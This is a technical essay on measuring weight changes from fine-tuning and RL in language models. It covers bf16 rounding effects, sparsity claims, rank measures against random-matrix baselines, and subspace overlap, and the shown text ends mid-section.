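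Their RL runs used a learning rate of 0.000003. At that rate, a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 steps in the same direction to cross the threshold, and even a single step at the default upper limit, 0.00003, would not cross it. Most weights in language models are about this large. The median was between 0.010 and 0.018 in the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined, and 95% to 98% of weights were too large for one typical step to change their bf16 value. During training, they found that about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% kept the same bf16 value.

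What happens to these small steps depends on how the developer stores the weights during training:

- **Weights in bf16 throughout.** Each small step disappears when the result is rounded, and the next one starts from the same place. A thousand steps of 0.000003 in one direction should carry a weight from 0.01 to 0.013, but it would stay at 0.01.
- **A master copy in fp32.** This 32-bit format is precise enough to keep the small steps, so they add up. The bf16 version changes once the total crosses a threshold.

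Even if training keeps a master copy of the weights in higher precision, releasing the finished model in bf16 rounds them again. Any weight that ended in the same rounding interval where it started will look unchanged.

Rounding can also exaggerate a change. In bf16, the boundary between two neighbouring values near 0.01 is at 0.0099792. If a weight moves from 0.009978 to 0.009981, it crosses that boundary, and the stored value jumps by 0.000061, about 20 times the real change.

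Altaf ran into this problem in his first round of fine-tunes, when he kept the weights in bf16 and 77% to 98% of them never changed. After he switched to an fp32 master copy, at most about one weight in 100,000 was unchanged. Some kinds of training are more vulnerable than others because they move the weights less. According to his calculated norms, the typical weight moved by about 0.00055 over his whole SFT run, well above the threshold for a weight of 0.01. In his DPO run, it moved by only about 0.00007, less than twice the threshold.

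### Does reinforcement learning leave most weights alone?

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared ten public models with the checkpoints from which RL had started, counting DPO and similar preference methods as RL. They found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL for more than 8,000 steps directly from a base model, 86% of the weights were unchanged.

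They also tested whether training only the changed weights would be enough. After a normal training run, they noted which weights had changed, went back to the starting model, and trained only those weights with the rest frozen. For PRIME, an RL method, the restricted run scored 72.2% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 69.8% for the full run. For DPO, the average over five tests was 41.9%, compared with 40.3%. The two runs also ended with nearly the same weights. For DPO, 94.0% of the weights matched to within 0.00001, and for PRIME, 90.5% did. All of them matched to within 0.0001.

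The scores are good evidence that the remaining weights weren't needed in those runs. The perfect match is weaker evidence, because a tolerance of 0.0001 is large for updates this small. In Altaf's DPO run on a different model, the typical weight moved by less than that in total, so the same test would count most of the fine-tuned weights as identical to their starting values.

Mukherjee and colleagues thought the main cause was the training data. A model needs little adjustment when it trains on text it would probably have written anyway, and in RL a model usually trains on its own answers. As evidence, they found that 91.2% of weights were unchanged after SFT on a model's own correct answers, but only about 7% after DPO on unfamiliar data. Removing the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point lowered the share of unchanged weights only slightly, from 69.8% to 68.8%.

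RL training in bf16 changed only a small set of weights because of the number format, which undermines the idea that RL selects such a set. When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their RL training in fp32 for *RL's Razor*, the resulting models performed identically, but almost all the weights had changed.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken* (a different Zhu from the one behind the independence tests), reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They raised the learning rate so that more of the small steps would cross the rounding threshold, and few weights then stayed unchanged. They also objected to the fixed tolerance used by Mukherjee and colleagues, which counted differences of up to 0.00001 as no change. For weights smaller than about 0.002, bf16 values are more closely spaced than that, so a real change could go uncounted. Zhu and colleagues instead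 counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was exactly the same.

With this stricter test, RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. Two of the models are especially useful to compare because they started from the same 14-billion-weight base and performed similarly in maths. SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged, and RL left 68.3%. The lowest figures for RL, 38.4% and 36.3%, came from two versions of a model that was trained for unusually long, more than 3,000 steps on a mixture of subjects.

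The choice of test can change the result a great deal. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the fixed tolerance on some of the same models. They reported 77.4% of weights unchanged for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a maths model, where Zhu and colleagues had reported 53.8%. For DeepCoder-1.5B, the figures were 70.3% and 45.5%. The tolerance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Only about 5% of the weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model of the same size and family, are below 0.0016 in magnitude, and a 24-point gap would require many more small weights. The two groups may also have included different matrices or loaded files in different formats.

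| Study | What counts as unchanged | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | differs by at most 0.00001 | 68.5–96.0% | 6–15% |
| Zhu and colleagues | exactly the same stored value | 36.3–91.7% | 0.6–18.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | differs by at most 0.00001 | 46.5–85.7% | 2.3–60.4% |

The last row also shows that the share of unchanged weights can't reliably identify the training method. Wu and colleagues found that one SFT model kept 60.4% of its weights unchanged, while one RL model kept only 46.5%.

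Probably the best explanation for the general pattern is Miahi and Belilovsky's, that the low learning rates of RL keep most steps inside the intervals created by rounding. Developers choose those rates for stability. In their experiments, RL became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005, whereas Altaf used 0.00002 for SFT without trouble. Miahi and Belilovsky's figure of 99% unchanged is for a single step, so it isn't comparable with the table's figures for whole training runs. Because so few weights change in a step, a system that trains a model on one computer and generates answers on others can send only the weights whose bf16 values changed, which reduced each transfer for a 7-billion-weight model from 14 GB to about 140 MB.

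The data could still matter under this account. If the gradient for a weight keeps changing sign from one batch to the next, Adam's average of recent gradients stays close to zero, and so do the steps. Gradients may cancel out more in this way when the data is familiar. However, Mukherjee and colleagues drew some of their comparisons from public checkpoints, where the learning rate could easily have differed along with the data.

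Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the full explanation, because the RL software they used keeps an fp32 master copy of the weights. Small steps add up in that copy, so a weight that still has its old value at the end can't have been pushed consistently in one direction. That is right, but steps in random directions may be enough to leave a weight unchanged, because they add up only as the square root of their number. At a learning rate of 0.000001, which is common in RL, a thousand random steps would typically move a weight by about 0.00003, which is right at the threshold for a weight of 0.01 to round to a new value. By this rough calculation, we should expect a large share of weights to stay unchanged even if RL's updates aren't concentrated on particular weights.

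The two methods still differ. People normally run RL at a lower learning rate, which produces smaller updates, as the OLMo 2 stages show. But the fp32 rerun is consistent only with the claim that RL made a smaller change, not with the much stronger claim that RL changed only a small part of the network.

### Same places, different directions

Separate RL runs from the same starting model do tend to change the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different developers had trained from one 1.5-billion-weight model with different data and RL algorithms. For each pair, they computed the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of weights that changed in both models divided by the number that changed in at least one. For the query matrix in one middle layer, the average was 0.58. If two runs change shares $p$ and $q$ of the weights independently, the expected value is

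$$\frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

which came to 0.43 for these runs. To put that in more familiar terms, suppose each run changes 60% of the weights. Chance would give 36% of weights changed in both runs, and an overlap of 0.58 means about 44%. The other matrices in the layer gave similar results.

Mukherjee and colleagues had found the same tendency. When they repeated a DPO run with only the random seed changed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

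Much of this agreement may come from rounding. A smaller update is enough to change a small weight after rounding, and every run from the same starting model begins with the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that the changed weights included more small ones than chance would predict. They also found changes concentrated in particular rows of the query, key and value matrices and particular columns of the output matrix, a pattern that seems less likely to be a side effect of rounding.

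In another experiment, the researchers rotated the value and output matrices in two layers of a 4-billion-weight model, and also reordered the attention heads in one of those layers. Neither operation altered the function the model computes. After RL, the locations of the changed weights in those two layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run only as much as chance would predict, while the overlap elsewhere stayed high. This shows that the locations depend on how the starting weights are arranged. But the rearrangement also changes which entries are small, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rounding from a deeper tendency of RL to change certain parts of the network.

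Changing the same weights doesn't mean changing them in the same way. Consider two updates to a group of four weights:

$$(1,\ 1,\ -1,\ -1) \quad\text{and}\quad (1,\ -1,\ 1,\ -1)$$

Both updates change every weight, so their Jaccard overlap is 1, the maximum. But the cosine between them is 0, because two of the weights move in the same direction and two in opposite directions.

Something like this seems to happen in real models. Wu and colleagues compared two pairs of RL-trained maths models, one pair with 1.5 billion weights and the other with 7 billion, by computing the cosine between each pair's updates layer by layer. In nearly all layers the updates were close to perpendicular. Unrelated updates with millions of entries would be close to perpendicular too, so this result means that the runs had little in common, not that anything pushed them apart. Final rounding also adds some independent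 noise to each update, which moves the cosine closer to zero.

The lack of a shared direction may be one reason RL models are hard to merge. When Wu and colleagues combined two 7-billion-weight RL models with standard methods, accuracy on GSM8K fell below the average of the two originals. The same methods raised accuracy for two SFT models. So a high overlap in which weights changed is not evidence that two fine-tunes learned the same thing or can be safely combined.

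### Two checks for rounding

Some of a small update could be rounding, so it helps to check how much before drawing conclusions from it. The first check is the **exact-zero share**, the fraction of weights with the same stored value in both checkpoints. It requires no tolerance, but both checkpoints should be in the same format. The 0.0% for OLMo 2's SFT stage in the table of 13 pairs isn't informative, because Ai2 stored the starting checkpoint in fp32, and its extra digits make nearly every weight look different.

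For six of the seven base-and-instruct pairs, the exact-zero share was between 1.5% and 3.1%. It was 14% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 39% for the OLMo 2 DPO stage and 52% for the RL stage. Shares as high as the last three suggest that many of the real changes were too small for the format to record.

The second check, the **rounding floor**, applies to the directions of an update. Altaf draws a random error of up to half the bf16 spacing for every weight in each checkpoint, and subtracts one set of errors from the other. The result is a matrix that rounding alone could produce, and its largest singular value is the floor. Weyl's inequality guarantees that adding this matrix to an update can't create a new direction stronger than the floor, so any singular value above the floor reflects a real change.

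In most of Altaf's pairs, 91% to 100% of the directions were above the floor. The exceptions were the same three updates as before, with 78% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 13% for the DPO stage and 3% for the RL stage. The floor is somewhat too high for very small updates, so some real directions will fall below it, and the other 97% in the RL update can't all be assumed to be rounding. The simulation assumes independent errors in the two checkpoints, but a weight that barely moves rounds to the same value both times, and its errors cancel.

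The effect of rounding can also be estimated quickly without a simulation. The typical rounding error in bf16 is about 0.15% of a weight's size, so independent errors in two checkpoints would produce a relative change of about 0.2% even without training. The OLMo 2 DPO and RL updates, at 0.4% and 0.3%, are not far above that. An 8% update is about 40 times as large as the 0.2% change, so rounding hardly affects its measured size.

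If an update fails these checks, more analysis of the same files won't recover what rounding removed. Recovering it requires fp32 copies of both checkpoints, if the developer kept them. People who train their own models can avoid the problem by keeping the master weights in fp32, saving them in that format, and counting the unchanged weights before measuring anything else.

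## Counting the directions an update uses

Of two updates of the same size, one may change a matrix's output along a single direction, while the other spreads the change over thousands. Two studies of how many directions a fine-tune uses reached different results, both correct, because they measured rank differently. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL updates reach 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank, whereas Altaf found that a few directions dominate fine-tuning updates.

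### Five measures on one spectrum

Suppose a 100 by 100 update has one singular value of 10, four of 5, 45 of 1 and 50 of 0.5. Its spectrum, the list of these values, has a few strong directions and a long tail, like the spectra of real updates. The energy of a direction is its singular value squared, so the total energy is 100 + 100 + 45 + 12.5 = 257.5. The five strongest directions account for 78% of it.

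The table gives five measures of rank for this update, with approximate values for a random matrix of the same shape.

| Measure | Definition | This update | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of singular values at least 1% as large as the largest | 100 | 99 |
| Effective rank | exponential of the entropy of the singular values' shares of their sum | 68 | 80 |
| 90% energy rank | smallest number of directions that hold 90% of the energy | 37 | 51 |
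| Participation ratio | squared total energy divided by the sum of the squared energies | 5.3 | 50 |
| Stable rank | total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction | 2.6 | 25 |

The threshold is 1% of the largest singular value, 10, or 0.1, and all 100 singular values exceed it. For the 90% energy rank, the target is 90% of 257.5, or 231.75. The top five directions contribute 200 and each of the next ones adds 1, so 32 more are needed and the rank is 37. The singular values add up to 100, so their shares are 0.10, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005. The entropy of those shares is 4.23, and its exponential is 68. The participation ratio is 257.5² / 12,548 = 5.3, and the stable rank is 257.5 / 100 = 2.6.

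So the same update uses 100 directions or fewer than three, depending on the measure. The answers differ because the measures give different weight to the strongest directions. If $p_i$ is the share of the energy in direction $i$, three of the measures belong to one family:

$$R_\alpha = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

At $\alpha = 0$, $R_\alpha$ counts every nonzero direction, and the threshold count is a practical version of this. At $\alpha = 2$ it is the participation ratio, and as $\alpha$ goes to infinity it approaches the stable rank. $R_\alpha$ never increases with $\alpha$, so the stable rank is never above the participation ratio for any matrix, random or trained. The order of the values is therefore uninformative, and each value is informative only through how far it falls below the value for a random matrix.

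The term "effective rank" can refer to two different measures. *Timber* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that works with either plain or squared singular values, and uses the plain ones, as the table does. With squared values, the effective rank of the invented update would be 13 instead of 68.

### What a random matrix scores

A random matrix has stronger and weaker directions too. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes how its singular values are distributed. For a large $m$ by $n$ matrix with independent random entries of typical size $s$, nearly all the singular values lie between $s\,|\sqrt{m}-\sqrt{n}|$ and $s(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})$. The upper limit is the noise edge, and the largest singular value is very close to it. Since the total energy is about $s^2mn$, the stable rank is

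$$\frac{s^2\,mn}{s^2(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})^2} = \frac{mn}{(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})^2}$$

The typical size $s$ cancels, so this baseline depends only on the matrix's shape. For a square matrix it is $n/4$, or 25 for the 100 by 100 example. The other values in the last column of the table also follow from the law.

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the formula gives 25% of the maximum rank for the square query matrix, 49% for the 4,864 by 896 gate matrix and 53% for the 128 by 896 key matrix. Altaf checked these predictions by subtracting one set of random starting weights for the model from another, and got 25%, 49% and 54%.

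The baseline varies so much that each matrix needs its own. After one of Altaf's instruction fine-tunes, the stable rank of the value matrix's update was 25% of the maximum. The value matrix is 128 by 896, and pure noise of that shape scores 54%, so the update was about twice as concentrated as noise. In a square matrix, 25% would be the score for pure noise.

People had compared updates with noise before. *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals* (2023) plotted the singular values of updates to RoBERTa-Large, an older language model, beside a Marchenko–Pastur curve, and reported that the updates had much lower effective ranks than the original weights. Altaf's contribution was to apply the noise baseline to each measure separately and add control runs that show which features of an update depend on what the model learned.

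### Matched training on four kinds of text

Altaf fine-tuned every attention and MLP weight in two base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M. Each model had four separate runs on different text:

- 10,000 instructions with example answers
- Wikipedia articles
- Python code
- the same Wikipedia articles with the words of each in random order

Within each model, all four runs used the same optimiser settings and made three passes over nearly the same number of tokens, about 1.75 million for Qwen and 1.9 million for SmolLM2. He repeated the first three kinds of run with a new random seed and a new data sample. The table gives the Qwen results as percentages of the maximum rank, averaged over 168 matrices. It includes two DPO runs, which started from the instruction-tuned model.

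| | Threshold count | Effective rank | 90% energy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 97.3 | 81.6 | 54.1 | 38.1 | 9.7 |
| Wikipedia | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.1 | 36.5 | 9.3 |
| Python code | 97.5 | 81.7 | 54.3 | 37.4 | 9.4 |
| Shuffled words | 94.1 | 74.5 | 44.0 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| DPO | 96.6 | 81.0 | 53.6 | 29.5 | 5.3 |
| DPO, half the preferences swapped | 96.7 | 81.1 | 53.7 | 30.4 | 5.5 |
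| Pretrained weights | 97.6 | 84.6 | 59.0 | 53.7 | 17.8 |
| Noise | 99.6 | 92.8 | 71.6 | 75.4 | 43.6 |

By the threshold count, the instruction update has 97% of full rank and noise has 99.6%, so they look almost the same. By stable rank, noise is 4.5 times as high as the update. The gap is much larger on SmolLM2, where the update's stable rank is 2.5% of the maximum and that of noise is 35%, about 14 times as high.

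The 1% threshold is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. When Altaf counted only the singular values above 10% of the largest, the share counted fell to 79% for the Qwen instruction update but was still 96% for noise.

In the instruction update, the strongest direction of a matrix holds 4.2% of the energy on average, seven times its share in noise. When Altaf removed that direction, the update's stable rank was still only 12.6%, against 44% for noise treated the same way, so that direction alone doesn't explain the gap.

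The pretrained weights are a harder baseline to beat than noise, because any matrix produced by training has some structure. On average, the updates are more concentrated than the weights they change, by about a factor of two on Qwen and four to seven on SmolLM2 for the runs on ordinary text. Exceptions include Qwen's down matrices, where the instruction update is about as concentrated as the original weights.

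### Why "high rank" and "concentrated" are both true

The best-known evidence that full fine-tuning produces high-rank updates comes from Biderman, Portes and colleagues' *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code and counted how many directions held 90% of each update's energy. At the earliest checkpoint, after 0.25 billion tokens, the count was already 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA. It kept rising with more training and was higher in the MLP than in attention. For one 4,096 by 4,096 query matrix, it was over 1,500.

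By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a random matrix of the same shape would need about 2,090 directions to hold 90% of its energy, so this update is less diffuse than its 90% energy rank suggests. A long tail of weak directions raises that rank even when the first few directions are far stronger than they would be by chance.

Biderman and colleagues compared their results with noise using the whole fine-tuned matrix rather than the update alone. The matrix's spectrum looked almost the same as the original's, and they found that adding a little random noise to a matrix also leaves its spectrum almost unchanged. They concluded that the spectra of fully fine-tuned weights are not unusual. That is right for the fine-tuned matrix, but the update is only a small part of it, so an unusual update can be present without visibly changing the matrix's spectrum.

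They also warned that although full fine-tuning usually produces a high-rank update, a low-rank one might work just as well. In their tests on code, a LoRA of rank 256 matched full fine-tuning when the training data was instructions, solving 49.8% of programming problems compared with 49.7%. After training on 20 billion tokens of plain code, it solved 22.4%, compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning.

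The 99% figures for RL are weaker evidence of a diffuse change, because plain rank is high for almost any scattered set of entries. A diagonal matrix with one nonzero entry in each row, for example, has full rank. Rounding also adds scattered errors, so a tiny update stored in bf16 will have nearly full rank whatever the training did. The threshold count is above 90% in the OLMo 2 preference and RL stages, but rounding alone could account for most of those directions.

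A LoRA's chosen rank limits how many directions its update can use, but people tend to treat it as the number in use. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping trained LoRAs of every size from rank 1 to the full width of the layer, on two RoBERTa models and three language tasks. The stable rank of the updates grew much more slowly than the permitted rank and stayed within a narrow range. A LoRA of rank 256 may therefore have most of its energy in a few directions.

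### Does the concentration come from what the model learned?

If post-training only teaches a model a style of answering, its updates might be unusually concentrated. Altaf's control runs tested this, and instruction tuning did not stand out. On Qwen, the stable ranks were 9.7% for instructions, 9.3% for Wikipedia and 9.4% for code, and the differences were within the spread between layers. On SmolLM2 the kind of text did matter, but instructions were in the middle at 2.5%, between Wikipedia at 2.0% and code at 3.4%. Repeating the SmolLM2 runs moved these values by at most 0.03 points.

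The code runs took far fewer optimiser steps than the others because all runs were matched by number of tokens and Python files are long. When Altaf trained on code for as many steps as on instructions, the updates became less concentrated, at 11.4% on Qwen and 4.2% on SmolLM2. This fits Biderman and colleagues' finding that updates spread over more directions as training goes on.

For preference training, he ran DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers, then ran it again as a control with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs. The control had the same text but no consistent preference to learn. On new pairs, the real DPO model favoured the better answer 65% of the time and the control 51%, which is about chance. Yet the two updates had almost the same stable rank, 5.3% and 5.5%.

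Altaf also compared the 16 strongest output directions of each pair of updates and scored their overlap from 0 to 1. The real DPO run scored 0.27 with the control and 0.28 with a repeat of itself, while random directions would score about 0.04. So the DPO update's spectrum and strongest directions come almost entirely from training on those texts with that method, rather than from the preferences. However, the control shared its unswapped half with the real run, and Altaf tested only one model with fairly weak preference learning, so stronger training might leave a clearer trace.

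Training on different text changes an update's directions more than the shape of its spectrum. On SmolLM2, pairs of runs on the same kind of text scored between 0.34 and 0.51, while pairs on different kinds scored 0.12 or 0.13. Those lower scores are still about six times the score for random directions.

Training on shuffled words produced the most concentrated updates, with a stable rank of 4.2% on Qwen and 0.9% on SmolLM2, where a single direction held 21% of the energy. Shuffling preserves how often each word appears, so the update may mostly push the model towards common words. Altaf found some sign of this in the later layers, but the instruction and code updates showed it too, so he left the result unexplained. Still, the result shows that a concentrated update doesn't necessarily mean the model learned something precise and meaningful.

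### Is the long tail noise?

Most of the energy in these updates is in the long tail of weak directions. If that tail is only random movement left over from training, the few strong directions are the real update and the tail can be discarded.

*Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) builds a repair method on this assumption. The method estimates the noise level in each matrix from the median singular value, then deletes every direction whose singular value is below a cutoff slightly above the noise edge. For a square matrix, the cutoff is 2.858 times the median. The median in the invented spectrum is 0.75, so the cutoff is 2.1 and the method keeps only the top five directions.

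They fine-tuned two models of 3 and 4 billion weights on seven tasks each, then tested the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Where fine-tuning had lowered a score by at least three points, deleting the tail recovered 81% of the loss on average. It kept 97% of the accuracy on the trained task and 73% of the improvements on other benchmarks. Blending the fine-tuned weights with the original ones recovered 76% of the losses and kept 98% of the accuracy on the trained task, but only 56% of the improvements on other benchmarks. So deleting the tail mostly helps to preserve those improvements, and much of the recovery comes from making the update smaller by any method.

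*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) argues that training produced the tail systematically and that it is not noise. In the paper's RL updates, the first singular value is large, the next few drop quickly, and the rest decline in an almost straight line. But the sorted singular values of a random matrix also decline in nearly a straight line over most of their range, so the pattern fits either explanation. A comparison with a noise baseline would have shown this.

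Dividing the spectrum at the noise edge is more cautious. For each released pair of models, Altaf counted the singular values of the update that were larger than any in a random matrix of the same size and shape. The average count per matrix was between 22 and 243, depending on the pair. The directions above the edge cannot be noise, but those below it may be either noise or weak, useful changes that this test can't distinguish from noise.

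### The effective rank of the weights themselves

Wu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *Sparsity Curse*) measured the effective rank of the full weight matrices before and after post-training, rather than that of the update. They compared seven pairs of base and instruct models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and found almost no difference. One attention key matrix in Qwen3-14B had an effective rank of 935 in both versions. They took this as evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that post-training adds little beyond a style of answering.

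The measurement is sound, and others have found similar results. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, followed 12 series of models through the stages of post-training. At every stage, the singular values before and after training had a cosine similarity of more than 0.9999.

But almost any update of this size would leave the effective rank unchanged. By Weyl's inequality, adding an update can't change any singular value of a matrix by more than the update's spectral norm. For example, if a random update 10% as large is added to a random matrix, the sum is another random matrix, with entries about 0.5% larger. Effective rank doesn't depend on overall scale, so it stays the same.

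Weyl's inequality doesn't guarantee that a small update leaves the effective rank of real weights nearly unchanged, because small singular values can still change a lot relative to their size. Altaf therefore measured the change in seven pairs of base and instruct models, two of which Wu and colleagues had also used. He then replaced each real update with a random one of the same size. Neither kind of update changed the effective rank by more than 0.5%. For Qwen3-0.6B, the real update changed it by 0.13% and the random one by 0.50%, even though the random one ruined the model's ability to do maths.

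The random updates changed the effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times as much as the real ones did. So post-training changes the spectrum less than noise does, but this shows only in comparison with random updates, and it is a much weaker claim than saying post-training is superficial.

Effective rank can even stay constant through a complete rewrite, because it depends only on the singular values and ignores the directions they belong to. Take the matrix from the first worked example and exchange its two outputs:

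$$W_{\text{old}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices have singular values 4 and 3, so their effective ranks are identical, even though the relative change is 141% and the strongest output direction has turned by 90 degrees. Wu and colleagues inferred from the unchanged effective rank that post-training largely preserves the weight matrices' singular directions. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from effective rank, which depends only on the singular values.

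In practice, most of the useful change seems to be in the directions. Qi and colleagues split each update into a part that only rescales the original singular values and a part containing everything else, then removed the rescaling. In 24 of the 25 cases they examined where post-training had improved a model's maths scores, the model without the rescaling scored within 4.3 points of the full one. The exception was a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its much larger R1, where removing the rescaling lowered the score by 20.3 points. A measure that depends only on singular values is therefore a poor way to find out what post-training did.

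A more direct way to test the hypothesis is to measure how much information it takes to make a model perform well. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) does this by searching for the shortest program that adapts a model to a task. Pretraining made strong performance possible, and post-training greatly shortened the program needed to achieve it. For post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits, little more than a kilobyte, gave almost no improvement over shorter ones. Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3's best maths score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, although the post-training data included training examples for the maths test. These results support part of the hypothesis, and they don't depend on the rank of any matrix.

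### The Timber edit

Wu and colleagues also proposed Timber, a way to improve instruct models without training. It computes the effective rank of each update, keeps that many of its strongest directions, and multiplies the remaining singular values by a factor λ of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The aim is to move the model slightly back towards its base version, which tends to give more varied answers.

They reported average gains of 0.4 to 1.7 points across their seven models. They chose λ for each model using a separate maths test, but every time the chosen value also had the highest average of the three on the reported benchmarks, so some of the gain could be luck. With λ fixed at 0.2, the gains are smaller overall, ranging from 0.04 to 1.7 points.

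The largest gain for Qwen3-0.6B was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, where accuracy rose from 23.7% to 28.8%, a difference of about ten questions. It came from the mildest setting, λ = 0.8, which keeps the tail at four-fifths strength. Removing the tail completely gave 23.4%, slightly below the unedited model. If the tail were harmful, it would be odd for weakening it by a fifth to help but for removing it completely not to.

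The edit is also tiny. The effective rank of an update is close to that of noise, so the cutoff is very high. For Qwen3-0.6B, Altaf found that the cutoff keeps 83% of the directions and 98.9% of the energy. The remaining directions have about 10% of the update's norm, and shrinking them by a fifth changes the weights by roughly 0.3% of their size, which is less than twice the typical bf16 rounding error.

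Altaf tried the edit on the same model and could not reproduce the gain. His unedited model scored 25.9% on GPQA-Diamond, and the three edited versions scored between 26.4% and 26.9%. The margins of error were about three points, so his results rule out a five-point gain under his settings but not a gain of one or two points. He used his own prompts and a lower limit on answer length than Wu and colleagues did. When he doubled the limit for the unedited model and the λ = 0.2 edit, the scores hardly changed.

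He also compared the edit with simpler ones on all 1,319 GSM8K problems. Pass@8, the share of problems the model solves at least once in eight attempts, is a rough measure of how varied its answers are.

| Edit to the update | Change in accuracy | Change in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Timber, λ = 0.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Timber, λ = 0.5 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Tail halved, with the stable rank as the cutoff | +0.6 | +1.8 |
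| Whole update scaled to about 75% | +3.4 | +2.7 |

Neither Timber result is distinguishable from zero. Scaling down the whole update worked best, which suggests that a smaller update helps on this test and that the choice of directions adds nothing. On GPQA-Diamond, Altaf scaled the whole update down further, to roughly two thirds, and accuracy seemed to fall by 3.1 points, with a wide margin of error. So shrinking the update isn't a general improvement either.

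This doesn't contradict Abro and Tahir's repair, which deletes far more of the spectrum and was applied to models that narrow fine-tuning had damaged. Altaf tested only one of Wu and colleagues' seven models, and not in the mode where it reasons at length before answering, so small gains on the others remain possible. But there is no good evidence that effective rank is the right cutoff.

### What low rank does and does not show

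A stable rank far below the noise baseline shows that an update is not random, but not that it came from a fine-tune. The difference between two unrelated trained models can be just as concentrated, as the OLMo 2 mismatch showed. A low stable rank also doesn't identify the training method or what the model learned, since training on half-swapped preferences or scrambled articles produces concentrated updates too.

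Rank also doesn't measure the size of an update, since multiplying the update by a thousand leaves all five measures unchanged. Alibaba's maths specialist has 20 times the relative change of the Qwen2.5-0.5B instruct model, but its update has a lower stable rank, at 20% of the maximum compared with 28%. The maths specialist would therefore look like the more targeted change if judged by rank alone.

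High rank is equally unreliable as a sign of a large or complicated change. Increasing every weight in a matrix by 1% gives an update with the same rank as the matrix, usually full, but one number is enough to describe it. *HYPERADAPT* (Gurung and Campbell, 2025) uses this idea in a training method that learns one multiplier for each row and column of a matrix. That is 8,192 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, compared with 131,072 for a LoRA of rank 16, yet the updates are nearly full rank in many layers. On a standard set of language tasks with RoBERTa-Large, the method averaged 86.9, against 87.8 for LoRA and 88.9 for full fine-tuning.

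The most useful figures for judging a real update are the stable rank of each matrix, compared with its own noise baseline, and the number of singular values above the noise edge. The effective rank is worth adding, also with its baseline, for comparison with published work. All three describe only the update, so they don't show whether its strong directions replaced those of the original weights.

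## Measuring whether the original structure survives

Two updates can have the same size and rank but affect the original matrix very differently. Take a matrix with 4 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding 1.5 to the 4 strengthens the direction that was already strongest. Adding 1.5 to the 3 gives 4 and 4.5, so the second-strongest direction becomes the strongest. Both updates have a relative change of 30% and rank 1. Telling them apart requires comparing the leading directions of the old and new matrices.

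### Principal angles and subspace overlap

Comparing the subspaces that the leading directions span is safer than comparing the directions one at a time. If the matrix also had a third diagonal entry of 1, the second update would swap the order of the two strongest directions. Compared one at a time, each would look completely replaced, even though the same two directions are still the strongest.

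A set of $k$ principal angles describes how two such $k$-dimensional subspaces differ. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If the columns of $U_{\text{old}}$ and $U_{\text{new}}$ are the $k$ strongest output directions of each matrix, the singular values of $U_{\text{old}}^{\top}U_{\text{new}}$ are the cosines of the principal angles. The input directions, in the columns of $V_{\text{old}}$ and $V_{\text{new}}$, have their own set of angles.

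Subspace overlap, which Turkoglu and colleagues call the Spectral Stability Index (SSI), averages the squared cosines over both sides. Because a squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values, that average is

$$\text{SSI}_k = \frac{\lVert U_{\text{old}}^{\top}U_{\text{new}}\rVert_F^2 + \lVert V_{\text{old}}^{\top}V_{\text{new}}\rVert_F^2}{2k}$$

They used $k = 32$ and found the same broad patterns with 64 and 128.

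This measure also needs a baseline, because two unrelated $k$-dimensional subspaces of an $n$-dimensional space have an average overlap of $k/n$. If $k$ equals the full width of a square matrix, the overlap is always 1. With 32 directions, the average for unrelated subspaces is less than 0.01 for a matrix 4,096 wide but 0.25 for one 128 wide. Presto, one of the satellite-image models that Turkoglu and colleagues tested, is only 128 wide, and its overlap fell by 0.52 when they compared 4 directions instead of 32.

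### Turning without stretching

Singular-value drift measures how much the strengths of the directions changed, regardless of where the directions point:

$$d = \frac{\lVert \sigma(W_{\text{new}}) - \sigma(W_{\text{old}})\rVert}{\lVert \sigma(W_{\text{old}})\rVert}$$

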